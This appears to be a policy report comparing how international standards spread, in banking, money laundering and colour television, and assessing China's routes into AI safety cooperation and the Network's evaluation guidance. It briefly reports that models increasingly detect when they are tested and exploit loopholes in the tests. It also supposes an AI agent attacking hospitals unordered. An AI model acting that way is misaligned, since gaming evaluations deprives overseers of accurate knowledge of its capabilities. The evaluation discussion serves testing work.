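The Financial Action Task Force's first list, in June 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and several small islands, none of them members at the time. Some governments saw this as rich countries judging everyone except themselves. That criticism is less fair today, because the task force has since put several members on its grey list, including Turkey and South Africa.

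Russia passed new laws, came off the first list in 2002 and became a full member in 2003, three years after it was listed. China was never on the list, but it also changed its laws before joining. It became an observer in 2005, adopted a general law against money laundering in October 2006 and underwent a review. The members admitted it in June 2007, although the reviewers had found gaps it still had to close.

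China faced tougher entry terms at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) than at the IAEA in 1983, where members asked for few commitments in advance. Membership also gave China real influence. A Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, became FATF's president in July 2019, 30 years after the G7 created it. By that September FATF had grown from 16 members to 39, according to *Keynote Address by DAG Hri Kumar Nair, S.C* (Nair, 2019). Nair, a senior government lawyer in Singapore, thought FATF had achieved much but should examine whether it was still relevant.

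### What listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF paper that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In a $100 billion economy, that would mean $7.6 billion less in foreign loans and investment. The estimate is uncertain because a government that fails a review often has other problems that put investors off, and the researchers could not account for all of these. But even a third of that amount would be a large loss for a poor country.

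Some of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In 2013 the British bank Barclays, citing the risk of money laundering, decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including those that Somalis in Britain used to support relatives in Somalia. Somalia had almost no working banks, so families could not easily switch to another channel. FATF had not told Barclays to drop a whole type of customer, and it has since advised banks against doing so. But a bank earns little from such accounts and faces large fines if it misses a criminal, so closing them is often the cheapest way to comply.

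Poorer governments also have to pay for the system. They need investigators, supervisors and a unit to analyse suspicious payments, even where most people use cash and the police have more urgent problems. Kenya went on the grey list in February 2024, and its officials had to spend scarce time working to get it off. Kenya may gain from less corruption and cleaner banks, but it did not choose which problems to tackle first.

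### Adoption on paper

The strongest reason to doubt these success stories is that a country can adopt a rule without following it. A 1995 law required China's banks to hold 8% capital, so a count of laws would have listed China as an adopter from then on. But by the late 1990s the largest state banks had so many bad loans that several were insolvent by ordinary accounting. The government put new money into them in 1998 and then moved about 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans to special companies.

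Rich countries had a less obvious version of the same problem. From 1996 the Committee let banks use their own statistical models to calculate some of the capital they needed, and Basel II extended this in 2004. Lower estimates of risk meant lower capital requirements, so banks had a reason to prefer optimistic models. At the height of the 2007–09 crisis, many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios. The Committee's own studies found what BIS calls "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks measured risk, which meant that two banks reporting the same ratio could be very differently prepared for losses.

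The Committee responded with peer reviews and, in 2017, with limits on how far models could reduce a bank's capital. Between 2012 and 2016 reviewers compared every member's rules with the agreed text. They rated China "compliant" in 2013 and the European Union "materially non-compliant" in 2014, so China, a latecomer, kept closer to the text than some of the countries that had invented the system. The grades covered only the written rules, so they did not show that Chinese banks were safer than European ones.

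FATF reported a similar gap in 2022. It found that 76% of countries had laws that satisfied its recommendations, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many did far worse when reviewers assessed whether the laws were effective.

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested one of the rules by posing as customers and emailing more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients in 182 countries. Such firms are supposed to find out who will really own the company, since criminals use anonymous companies to hide money. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in rich countries were more careless than those in the tax havens that FATF had spent years pressing.

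These findings weaken the two clubs' claims, but adoption still has some value. Reviewers can measure countries against a written rule, and many governments corrected their bank rules during the Basel reviews. The email experiment also suggests that pressure works, because the tax havens had been under more of it. Small groups can probably spread a text across the world fairly quickly, but good practice seems to take much longer, including in the countries that wrote the text.

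### Three ways to send a colour picture

Countries did not agree on a common standard for colour television. In the 1960s, the International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR, from its French initials) was responsible for finding one. It was part of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and its members included the United States, the Soviet Union and most of Europe. The CCIR could recommend a system, but no country had to use it.

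Three competing systems each added colour to a black-and-white signal that older sets could still display. The American system, NTSC, dated from 1953. It encoded the hue in the timing of a wave, so a small timing error in transmission could turn a face green. West Germany's PAL reversed part of the colour signal on every other line so that the errors on neighbouring lines cancelled out. France's SECAM sent two pieces of colour information on alternate lines, and the set stored one until the other arrived. The three systems shared about 95% of their technology, according to *Economic Impact of Technology Standards* (2018), a study by the economics consultancy Compass Lexecon.

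Governments cared about the other 5% because it determined who would own the patents and sell the sets. An adviser to the French information minister wrote in 1965 that West German producers' costs were 25 to 30% lower than French producers'. He warned that if both countries used the same system, French factories would have no protection from West German competition. Gaillard (2007), in *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)*, quotes the adviser's plan for winning Europe. France would first bind the Soviet Union to SECAM, and the other socialist countries would follow. East Germany's choice would then draw in West Germany, and PAL would collapse.

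The US government weakened its own case for NTSC by restricting exports of the video recorder that went with it. Crane's *TV technology and government policy* describes the dispute, which seemed at first to be about whether the recorder could help detect low-flying aircraft. Declassified documents later showed that the main objection rested on a mistaken belief that the Defense Department had paid to develop it. European broadcasters had little reason to buy a system if the US government might withhold part of it. The government lifted the restriction too late, on the eve of the CCIR's vote in Vienna in April 1965.

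### Vienna and Oslo

Two days before the Vienna meeting opened, France and the Soviet Union announced that they would cooperate on SECAM. The Soviet Union would pay no royalties and would bring Eastern Europe into the arrangement. In Vienna, 22 delegations favoured SECAM, 12 favoured PAL, 6 favoured NTSC and 3 gave no opinion.

Britain was among NTSC's supporters. The BBC had argued for NTSC partly because it hoped to exchange programmes with the United States. During the meeting, the minister responsible, Tony Benn, told Parliament that the British delegation was still under instructions to advocate NTSC (Hansard, 1965). By November Britain had switched to PAL. Its engineers had seen how much support PAL had in Western Europe, and the Foreign Office wanted to move closer to West Germany.

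Soviet engineers had designed a compromise, a fourth system later called SECAM IV that combined features of the others. BBC experts were interested, but colleagues reminded them that promoting a rival would not help Britain win support for PAL. By Gaillard's count, when the CCIR met again in Oslo in the summer of 1966, 15 delegations preferred the latest French system, 12 preferred PAL and 3 preferred SECAM IV.

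France then offered to give up its own system for SECAM IV if everyone else did the same. Britain and West Germany refused because it would delay their colour services. George Brown, an American delegate, told Haskett (1967, *What Happened at Oslo?*) that under the offer, everyone would have had to adopt the French system if SECAM IV failed after a year of research. Brown was not a neutral witness, because he was an executive at RCA, the company behind NTSC, but such a condition would explain why the offer failed.

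Delegations also varied greatly in size. West Germany sent 43 people to Oslo and Senegal sent one, while some countries sent nobody and let others represent them. Most of Western Europe later chose PAL. The Soviet Union, much of Eastern Europe, France and many former French colonies chose SECAM, and Canada, Japan and parts of Latin America used NTSC. These choices followed political ties more than technical merit, though the Cold War does not explain all of them, since France was a Western country that partnered with the Soviet Union.

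In ITU's *CCIR 50th Anniversary*, Richard Kirby, the CCIR's director, later called the failure inevitable because countries had already invested so much in systems that performed almost equally well. This is convincing for the United States, which had some ten million colour sets by 1966, but less so for Europe, where Brown thought there were perhaps a few hundred experimental ones. European governments had invested mainly in patents and prestige, which they could have given up more easily in 1966 than later.

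### Who paid for the split

French buyers seem to have paid a good deal for their country's separate television standards. In 1967 a television cost about 80% more in France than in West Germany. SECAM cannot explain that gap, because French colour broadcasts were only just beginning. But France had also chosen its own black-and-white standard in 1948, with 819 lines instead of the 625 that most of Europe adopted, and those sets cost 25 to 30% more to make. The price gap is therefore better evidence about the cost of separate national standards in general than about the cost of SECAM.

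French manufacturers did well at home, where imports supplied only 6% of colour sets in 1970 and 19% in 1976. SECAM's patents earned 500 million francs on 100 million francs of research. But the manufacturers did badly abroad. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own sets and paid no licence fees, so the large export market the French had hoped for never really appeared.

Broadcasters had to convert programmes between systems, which was expensive and made the picture worse. For an event such as the Olympic Games, each system could need its own camera crew and tons of equipment. Converters improved, and from the mid-1970s cheaper electronics let manufacturers build sets that could receive more than one system. By 1991 an American official saw the lasting effects as fairly mild, listing tolerable inconvenience, some loss of quality and the need to build different models for different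 countries (Marcus, 1991, *Technical Standards and Their Policy Implications*).

Engineers closed part of the gap in 1982, when the CCIR agreed on a common digital standard for studios. They needed a sampling rate that worked for both of the world's main line formats, and chose 13.5 million samples a second. This gives exactly 858 samples per line in the American format and 864 in the European one, and both use 720 of them for the visible picture. ITU (2007) attributes the agreement to years of laboratory tests and travel before the meeting, and to the new system favouring none of the three existing systems.

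Digital broadcasting still split into separate American, European and Japanese standards. This split cost less than the earlier one because digital sets share parts, such as the software that compresses the picture. It also gave importing countries bargaining power. Brazil chose the Japanese standard after Japan let it change the design and waived some of the royalties. Brazil then promoted its version to its neighbours.

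### Why two sets of rules spread and one did not

| | Bank capital | Money laundering | Colour television |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market that others needed | New York, London and Tokyo | International payments, mostly in dollars | No single market was essential |
| Penalty for staying out | Trouble opening branches or borrowing | Public listing and more checks by banks | Small, and a separate system protected local factories |
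| Later admission | China, India and Brazil in 2009 | Russia in 2003, China in 2007 | The rivals were members from the start |
| A rival with an alternative | None of similar weight | None of similar weight | France, West Germany and the United States each had one |
| Result | More than 100 adopters | About 200 commitments | Three systems |

Control of a market probably mattered most. A large bank can hardly operate without dollars, so the countries that controlled access to them could set conditions. By contrast, a government that rejected NTSC could still have television, and could even benefit because an incompatible system kept out foreign sets.

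The penalties were effective because private companies applied them. Banks and investors did much of the punishing of countries that stayed out, sometimes more harshly than officials had intended, so the Basel Committee and FATF did not have to persuade each government to do it. Countries that chose the SECAM colour television standard faced no comparable penalty.

Later admission cannot explain why the rules first spread, since China copied the 8% minimum long before it had a seat, but it may explain why they lasted. By 2009 some of the world's largest banks were Chinese, and a new capital standard written without China would have left them out or prompted Beijing to write its own. The offer of a seat could also speed up reform, as China's 2006 law suggests. But seats alone did not produce agreement in Oslo, where every major rival had one.

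The Basel Accord (1988) and FATF (1989) had no rival partly by luck. They were created as the Soviet bloc was falling apart, and no other group of countries had a financial system large enough to support different rules. In colour television, by contrast, France in 1965 had a working system, a government willing to pay for it and the Soviet Union ready to adopt it. These cases cannot show what happens when one side controls an important market and the other has a good alternative, because in finance the countries that made the rules had both advantages.

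Mobile telephones come closer to that situation. In the 2000s China backed its own third-generation system, TD-SCDMA, and its largest operator launched it in 2009. Few networks abroad used it. For the fourth generation, Chinese companies instead helped write one branch of a standard that operators around the world adopted. Patent ownership was also less concentrated by then. Compass Lexecon reports that the two largest owners held 42% of the inventions in second-generation standards and 23% of those in the fourth. China's home market was large enough to sustain its own system, but its manufacturers also wanted to sell telephones abroad.

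## Talks and scientific reports that include China without Network membership

Chinese companies helped write a mobile-phone standard that is now used worldwide. Chinese experts and officials already take part in several international efforts on AI. They advise on a scientific report that began at the Bletchley summit, sit on a new UN panel, vote in a standards committee and hold talks with the United States. If these efforts together already cover the Network's work, China has little need to join it.

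### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February, with help from more than 100 experts.

The Chinese government nominates a member of the report's Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. For the first edition it nominated Zeng Yi, the Beijing professor listed on CnAISDA's website. Bengio's team also recruits people directly. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers to the second edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group.

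Governments have little control over the text of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The writers consider the advisory panel's comments but decide which to use, so neither China nor Britain can veto a sentence. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line, which gives the summaries more political weight but also lets governments soften them. Bengio's arrangement probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part, since none has to endorse the result.

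For the second edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated panel members. They included every Network member except the United States, along with non-members such as India, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second. In November 2025, Bengio (2025) still counted 30 countries in *International AI Safety Report*, an update on technical safeguards. A nomination is a fairly weak form of backing, because the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government.

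The second edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, how people might misuse it, how it can malfunction, its wider effects on society, and how to manage these risks. It is narrower than the first, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio said a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. The change makes sense for a report on frontier AI, but it removed environmental effects, which Kenya had taken to the UN Environment Assembly only two months earlier. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for fair access to computing power and data.

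Some of the findings would help testers in any country, including China. For example, Bengio and his colleagues warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. But the writers were summarising existing research. They did not share private test questions, and nobody had to run a test to take part.

Nine of the British institute's staff worked in the report's secretariat, alongside five people from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The British institute coordinates the Network, and it already helps to produce a report that has Chinese advisers, apparently without the security problems that sharing test results would bring.

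### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus. Its 40 members also summarise existing research in an annual report, but they get their authority from the UN's member states.

Under the panel's draft rules in United Nations (2025), the Secretary-General would hold an open call for candidates and then recommend a list of 40 members to the General Assembly, which could approve the list but not swap names. He would have to consider expertise, geography and gender balance. States and others could nominate candidates. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Two are Chinese, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong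 University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and two are American.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the panel's members. WTOP (2026) reported that the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. According to Newsday, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

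Several of the Network's governments sided with China against the United States in the vote on a panel of scientists with no power over anyone. Voting on such a panel is much easier than letting a Chinese official see how a government tests a model for weapons risks. But the vote suggests that these governments have no general objection to discussing AI safety with China.

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments, companies and others can compare policies. The UN planned the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The resolution calls for the chairs of each session to summarize the discussion, but not for governments to negotiate an agreement. The 2026 session does not appear to have produced a joint test or shared testing method.

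The Dialogue's main value is that any UN member can attend, including small states that have nobody to send to a technical committee. China also has a reason to invest in it, since WAICO has made support for UN processes one of its priorities. It would be a poor place to settle technical details such as how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task, because most of the diplomats present would not have the relevant expertise.

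### A standards committee where China votes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards. In 2017 they set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and China votes alongside the United States, Britain, Japan and other Network countries.

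American and Chinese participants have worked closely in SC 42 from the start. The American standards body runs the secretariat, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei. A year later the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that now also includes BAAI. Some American engineers then stopped attending standards meetings with Huawei because they were unsure what they could legally tell its staff. The Commerce Department changed the rule in June 2020 so they could return, and later extended the exception to other listed organisations. It evidently decided that American companies would be harmed more by leaving the meetings to Huawei than by talking to it.

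One of the committee's standards on testing, ISO/IEC 24029-2, shows how this works. France proposed it, and Arnault Ioualalen, who runs the French company Numalis, led the drafting. ISO and IEC published it in August 2023. The standard explains how to use mathematical proof to check whether a neural network is robust, which roughly means that small changes to its input do not greatly change its answers.

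Suppose a network f looks at a photograph x and labels it "stop sign". The network is stable around that photograph, up to a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In words, no photograph that differs from the original by ε or less gets a different label. Ordinary testing can try only some of these photographs, because even if 100 pixels could change and each had two possible values, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. A formal method instead works out, layer by layer, the range of values that the network could produce for all of them. If "stop sign" scores highest across the whole range, the tester has proved that the network is stable for all these photographs.

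At least five member countries normally have to promise to provide experts before work on such a standard can begin. The experts write drafts, and the national bodies comment on them. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. China, like Singapore and Britain, had one vote on the French proposal. ISO does not publish how each country voted or who suggested which changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much China influenced the text.

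A proof of this kind suits a small neural network that reads road signs. It is far less useful for a frontier model, because the model is enormous and its mistakes are hard to write as a formula. Nobody could use it to find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a company's computer network. SC 42 has since begun a series on testing AI, with a part on red-teaming, which is much closer to the institutes' work.

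ISO standards also have some legal weight, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. Network guidance is less likely to qualify, since so few countries wrote it. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write and often costs more than 100 Swiss francs to read, while the Network published its first best-practice document within two years of its launch and charges nothing.

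### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the meeting as a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. The American experts therefore had no technical counterparts with whom to discuss testing.

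Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. This time economic officials took the lead. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would head the American side. Fudan University saw a practical reason for this, since the two trade teams already met often and had a stable way of working. It also expected the talks to lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls. Bessent's role gives the talks political weight, but a finance ministry is unlikely to have staff who can explain why two testers got different scores.

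The officials met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early about possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. After the visit, both governments published what they had agreed.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side, and they are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", throughout, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026".

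But the commitments are vague. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

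### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. It is unclear whether their conversation counted as the exchange promised for November.

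It is also unclear exactly what the two countries agreed, because most of what is known comes from officials' later statements. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Trump spoke of a shared need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint", a discrepancy that a published text would have prevented. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which was hardly a new concession because Chinese officials had used the phrase in September.

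The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

| Subject | Where the commitment appears | What it leaves open |
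|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September | Who attends and what they exchange |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's oral account, November | What the guardrails are |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

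In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, so precise wording matters even more. It could apply to both a drone that picks its own target and a program that plans fuel deliveries, and the two militaries might have very different views of which decisions it covers.

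### When a hotline helps

The incident channel is the only one of these arrangements meant for emergencies. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in China begins to attack American hospitals without anyone ordering it to. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government. In a quick call, Chinese officials could explain that it was an accident, and they could help shut down the servers.

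A call between governments only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The other side also has to believe the caller, which is harder if it has no technical staff who can check the claim. Asia Society argued that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process".

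A hotline would also miss much of what testers learn. For example, the weak safeguards that the British and American institutes found in Kimi K3 might not have counted as an incident, because nothing had yet gone wrong. The channel could carry such findings if the two governments extend it to the early warnings that their officials discussed in New York. That is probably the most useful detail they could settle at their next meeting.

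### What a seat would still add

| Channel | Shares test methods | Describes risks | Sets standards | Handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Only by summarising published research | Yes | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Only in general discussion | Yes | No | No |
| ISO and IEC committee | Yes, once experts agree on a text | Partly | Yes, voluntary ones | No |
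| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Not so far | Yes, in private | No | Planned |

One can make a good case from this that China does not need a Network seat. Every task in the table has a channel, at least on paper. Some of these channels also give China better terms than the Network probably would. China has a full vote in SC 42 and meets the United States as an equal in the bilateral talks, while Adan and colleagues' proposal for associate membership would have given it neither. American companies also have no reason to worry that a UN report will expose their unreleased models.

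The case for relying on these channels is weaker than their number suggests, because the United States has declined to back the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel. The United States and China are both fully committed to only two channels, the standards committee and their own talks. The committee is slow, and the talks have not yet produced any public technical work.

The more serious gap is that government testers don't run the same test and compare results through any of these channels. ISO comes closest, since staff from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, have worked on its AI standards, but experts there mostly negotiate a text. Network members run joint tests on the same model and compare results, so they can find out why their scores differ. Chinese scientists who attended some of the San Francisco meetings as individuals could hear about that work, but they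 did not test anything with the members.

This gap could be filled without giving China a seat in the Network. CAISI, the British institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each run the same published test on the same open-weight model, then exchange their settings and scores. They would not need to share secrets or unreleased models. The Shanghai laboratory already uses the British institute's software, and Trump and Xi could order the work now through their new dialogue.

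The two leaders could also cancel joint testing just as quickly. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States over an unrelated matter, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If China joined the Network, its testers would also work with colleagues from Singapore, Japan and Kenya, who could carry on with them while the American and Chinese governments were not speaking.

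## Whether the Network's guidance can be used worldwide

Joint tests require governments to keep talking to each other, but anyone can download published guidance and follow it without permission. The Network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026 and hopes that businesses and governments outside its ten members will use it. Most of those governments don't belong to WAICO either.

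### Who belongs to what

| | Members | How a country joins | How members decide | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine states and the EU | No published rule | No published rule | Voluntary guidance and joint tests |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Open to any state | Through a Council, by an unclear voting rule | Nothing yet in its own name |
| IAEA | 181 in December 2025 | Existing members vote, using published criteria | The Board prefers consensus but can approve safety standards by simple majority | Safety standards, mostly voluntary, and nuclear inspections |
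| ICAO | 193 in June 2026 | Open to most states by treaty, though wartime enemies needed a vote | Two-thirds of the Council, unless a majority of all members disapproves | Standards that members must follow or report departing from |

WAICO has the easiest entry rule of the four bodies and has produced the least.

If every EU state is counted, the Network covers 35 countries: the 27 EU states, including France, and eight others. SESEC listed 37 signatories of the WAICO agreement in August 2026. Kenya is in both groups, so together they covered 71 countries, leaving 122 of the UN's 193 members in neither.

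By November WAICO had a 38th founding member. If that country is a UN member outside the Network, the number of UN members in neither body falls to 121.

Counting the EU states individually is disputable, because the EU has one seat, which its AI Office fills. The nine states with their own seats are a better measure of how many countries wrote the guidance, since France is the only EU country among them and there is no public sign that officials from Bulgaria or Malta helped. On that count, 147 countries are in neither body. But the AI Office enforces a law that applies in all 27 EU countries, so if it adopted the Network's methods, developers would have to meet them throughout the EU. The figure of 35 is therefore a better measure of where the guidance might gain legal force.

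By either count, most countries have joined neither body. India, Nigeria and Egypt are among them, and could take testing advice from both.

### What the members agreed

The Network's eight points of agreement, which AISI published in February 2026, are very general. Testers should have clear objectives, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, and decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check the quality of their work, report each evaluation separately, state the main findings in plain language, show how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. No government is likely to object to these points, partly because they leave most practical decisions to the tester.

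The five questions that members left open were more contentious. Members had not agreed on whether testers should start from a risk model (an account of how a capability could lead to real harm), what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how uniform reports should be, or how to test a whole product rather than only the model inside it.

AISI summarised papers that individual members had written on three of these questions by July. The French institute advised testers with little money to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and to begin with a light test. Singapore's paper on testing whole products recommended using realistic test environments and grading with a mix of fixed rules, AI and people.

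Canada's institute argued for openness, except for material such as weapons-related test questions and methods of defeating safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), attributes differences in disclosure to the different positions and interests of developers, government agencies and independent researchers. There was no paper on risk models or report templates.

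The Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), develops five of the eight February points in detail. It contains no advice on reporting evaluations separately, writing plain-language findings or testing in several languages. The members left the interpretation of results out of scope, which may explain the first two gaps. The third is more surprising, because the Network had already run a test in ten languages.

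The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who did not build the model. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) adds that these include organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance covers computer-graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. The members left out tests of AI agents, of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much it helps a person carry out a task, so a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot would help a fraudster will need other advice.

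### The American draft behind the guidance

Readers of the Network's guidance will often need a second document, NIST AI 800-2, which the main text refers to ten times, usually for more detail. CAISI, the American member, wrote that document and released a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft reflects CAISI's experience testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations.

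The American draft has three parts, on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows the order of the first two but has no equivalent of the third. A tester who follows it will have scores but will need the US government draft for advice on interpreting them. That draft also describes the limits of automated tests. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that these tests work best on structured tasks with checkable answers and less well on subjective or changing ones.

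Relying on an existing text saved the members work, but it gives one of them unusual influence. The Network's bibliography still cited the draft in July, although comments had closed in March. CAISI could change a definition in the final version without the other nine members' agreement, and that would change what the Network's readers find when they look up the details. CAISI invited comments from anyone who tests AI or uses the results, so a laboratory in Shanghai could have emailed suggestions, but CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received.

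### Using the advice in Shanghai and Nairobi

Suppose a Kenyan regulator and a Chinese laboratory that tests frontier models both try to apply the guidance unchanged. The regulator wants to know whether a bank's chatbot explains loans correctly in Kiswahili.

The Network recommends that testers begin by surveying public benchmarks, writing down what each one is supposed to measure and reading some of the questions. They should avoid tests on which all strong models score too highly to be told apart, and consider whether a developer could have trained a model on the questions.

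The Chinese laboratory can do all of this. The regulator will probably get stuck, because few public benchmarks, if any, cover loan terms in Kiswahili. It would have to write its own questions, and the guidance does not cover how to build a test.

Testers should always grade different models' answers in the same way so that the results are comparable. They have more freedom in how they obtain the answers. If they want to find out what each model can do, they may need different prompts, because a single prompt might suit one model and handicap another.

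Testers also need to explain how they turn repeated attempts into a score. If a model has a chance p of solving a task and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A stricter tester might count the task as solved only if at least three of the five attempts succeed, which happens about 6% of the time. Three laboratories could therefore correctly report 20%, 67% and 6% for the same model. The Network asks testers to state their method, and both the laboratory and the regulator can easily do so.

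Using the same grader is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in China, so the Chinese laboratory would probably use a Chinese model to grade answers. The choice of grader makes little difference in mathematics, but a Chinese and an American model might grade the same answer about Taiwan's legal status differently, and so might the people who check their grades. Laboratories could avoid most of this trouble by sharing an open-weight grader and a set of answers graded by people from both countries, and by leaving out politically disputed questions.

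The most technical advice concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester might reword the instructions or give the model more time to reason, then check whether the score improves. But if the tester keeps making changes until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the score will partly reflect tuning to those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and most serious mistakes.

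Its remedy is to divide the questions into three sets. The tester explores with two to five questions, adjusts the set-up using 70–80% of the total, and keeps 20–30% for the final score. With 1,000 questions, this leaves about 250 for the final score. If the model answers half of them correctly, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

The same split would leave the regulator with too few questions for the final test. If it had written 100 questions, about 25 would remain, and the margin of error would be about 20 points. A score of 50% could then mean that the chatbot is wrong anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time. In a footnote, the Network explains that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. The regulator should therefore adjust the set-up on a handful of questions and save the rest for the final test.

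Testers should keep full logs, including every question and answer, the grader's output, the exact version of the model and the code, the settings, and the company that hosted the model, since a host may run a compressed version that performs worse. Free software can record most of this automatically, and the Network suggests Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese developer of the same name.

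Someone must then read the logs, because the model may have found the answers online or detected the test. This is probably the Kenyan regulator's largest continuing cost. The Network acknowledges that many testers are short of money but does not say which steps they may skip.

The Chinese laboratory could follow nearly all of this advice today, but the Kenyan regulator would have to adapt much of it, even though Kenya is a member of the Network and China is not. Skilled staff and suitable questions matter more for ordinary testing than membership does.

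### A Chinese standard beside the Network's

China also has its own testing standards. GB/T 45288.2, a 2025 national standard on measures and methods for evaluating large models, is the closest in subject to the Network's guidance. However, Chinese companies have felt more pressure from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a document about content safety that the standards committee TC260 published in 2024. It became the basis for the main national standard on generative AI.

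| | Network guidance, July 2026 | TC260 requirements, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Third-party evaluators | The company offering the service, or a firm it hires |
| Main subject | What a model can do | Illegal or harmful content |
| Questions | Existing benchmarks that suit the tester's aim | A bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks |
| Number tested | Enough for a reliable result within the budget | At least 1,000, drawn at random |
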